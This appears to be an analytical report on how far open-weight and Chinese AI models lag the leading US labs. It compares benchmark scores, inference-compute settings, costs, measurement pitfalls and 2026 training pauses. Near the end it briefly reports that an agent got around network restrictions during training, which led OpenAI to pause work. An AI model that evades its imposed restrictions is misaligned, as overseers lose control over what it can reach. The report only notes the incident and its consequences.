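Anthropic took 182 days to match GPT-5's level, but a slightly looser rule would make it 109, because Claude Opus 4.5 missed that level by only 0.1 points in November 2025. Meta was one of the largest users of AI chips in the world, but it did not stay close to the leaders and reached GPT-5's level just 12 days before Moonshot. Its lead over the open-weight models was larger than those 12 days suggest, because its Muse Spark scored well above Moonshot's K2.6.

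The order of the leading labs also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench by 78% to 61%. On the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a professional's, Opus 4.8 did acceptable work on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, so the gap between Anthropic's two models was larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

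### Comparisons at the highest inference settings

On Epoch AI's index, the versions that use the most compute score only slightly higher than the ordinary ones, which suggests that inference scaling itself has not produced a large lead. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 0.5 points above GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro 1.6 points above GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro 1.1 points above GPT-5.5. OpenAI's ordinary models gained about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the Pro setting was equivalent to roughly two to seven weeks of progress. These gains are much smaller than the 8-point average gap to the open-weight models. Benchmarks with a maximum score may understate what the setting adds on harder work.

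The gap is larger on long agent runs. On AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although each run allowed 100 million tokens. Stopping the test at that point would have put GLM-5.2 four months behind, but with the full budget the lag was almost seven months. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that small fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do, and they recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. CAISI allowed the equivalent of one million output tokens per task on PortBench, so it may have understated the leaders' advantage there.

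Runs that use the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short exercises that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, so a customer could buy about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI did not compare the models at equal cost, so its results don't show how much of the lag those extra attempts would remove. Extra attempts would help most on tasks where success can be checked reliably, and little on a long attack where the model stalls every time.

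### Before and after inference scaling arrived

If inference scaling gave the leading labs an advantage that others couldn't copy, the lag should have grown after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The limited evidence from before that date doesn't suggest that rivals were closer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models did not match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, for more than a year, until Meta's Llama-3-405B did. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first version of o1, although R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML.

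Epoch AI's general index also shows no sign that R1's successors closed the gap immediately. DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, scores 142.2, slightly below the 142.8 of the o1 version that OpenAI released in December 2024. The two count as level within the allowance for uncertainty, but the updated R1 came out five months later. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the original R1 had looked level with that o1 version after about five weeks.

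The most direct comparison, the rise from three months to four on Epoch AI's index, is weak evidence of a growing lag. The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, so it combines about 20 months before o1 with about 14 after. The one-month rise is also smaller than the two-month difference between Epoch AI's generous and strict rules. AISI's figures for the lag on hacking fell from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. CAISI fitted its trend lines only to models from o1 onwards, so they can't show what changed when o1 arrived. On SCSP's chart, the American lead over China shrank until January 2025 and then grew again during the year.

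These figures don't show the large, steady increase in lag that would follow if leading labs could keep the benefits of inference scaling to themselves. A modest increase remains possible. Without inference scaling, the lag might have shortened, since Chinese labs were gaining experience and funding, and distillation may have helped them keep up. Nobody can observe what the lag would have been.

Benchmark lags may also miss a change in how useful the followers are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is probably an exaggeration, but customers choosing a coding agent had better open-weight options in August 2026 than in January 2025, even if the measured lag was no shorter.

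AISI's figures also predate any test of how quickly open-weight models can match the newest abilities. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier gains. An open-weight model that matched them in December 2026 would be eight months behind, which is longer than AISI's latest estimate but within its range for 2025.

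### Reasons to distrust the measurements

A test is a poor measure of the gap between models once most of them score near the maximum. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 97.1%, Mythos Preview 99.5% and GPT-5.5 100%. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. An average that includes several easy tests will make a trailing model look closer than it is on hard ones, although CAISI's method reduces this problem by estimating each task's difficulty.

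Public questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month gap would give eight months, which is what CAISI found for V4 Pro, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The gap can also be overstated when evaluators use outside companies to run open-weight models, because a badly configured service can lower the score. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

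Models trained on a rival's answers, a method called distillation, may do better on familiar tests than at new work. Distillation is one possible explanation for K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. High scores can mislead for the leaders too. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's index, but they fell short of the employee standard in its November test of real work. A lead on the index may therefore overstate a model's advantage at work, and a follower's gains on the index may overstate how far it has caught up.

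Rankings are even less stable than lags because they change whenever anyone releases a model. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Changes to an index can also look like changes in the gap. In June, yaroslavvb recorded 60 for the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and 51 for GLM-5.2. In November, Ahmed reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis changed its method between those dates, so the 9-point and 18-point gaps can't be compared directly. Epoch AI also changed the statistical model behind its index on 4 November.

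When a lab keeps a finished model to itself, the lag measured from public releases is too short. If Alder finishes a model in June and releases it in September, a rival that matches it in December is six months behind but appears to be three. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not offered to the general public, scored 57% on the exploit test. GPT-5.5, the best public model in that comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI turned off the American companies' external safeguards for these runs, so ordinary customers would get less help from the public models than the scores suggest.

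Training pauses slowed the leaders in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning intended for its next products for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

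If the leaders stopped completely for six weeks and their rivals continued at the same pace, a four-month lag would shrink to about two and a half months. The real effect was probably smaller, because the labs paused only some of their work. Epoch AI's four-month average and AISI's July figures predate these pauses, so neither includes this effect.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, reports the argument of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Estimates of the lead run from two months to eight, so a three-month pause could use up all of it or less than half. Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation took effect in the autumn and should lengthen the lead. If the estimate is unchanged in early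 2027, those defences may have offset something else that shortened it.
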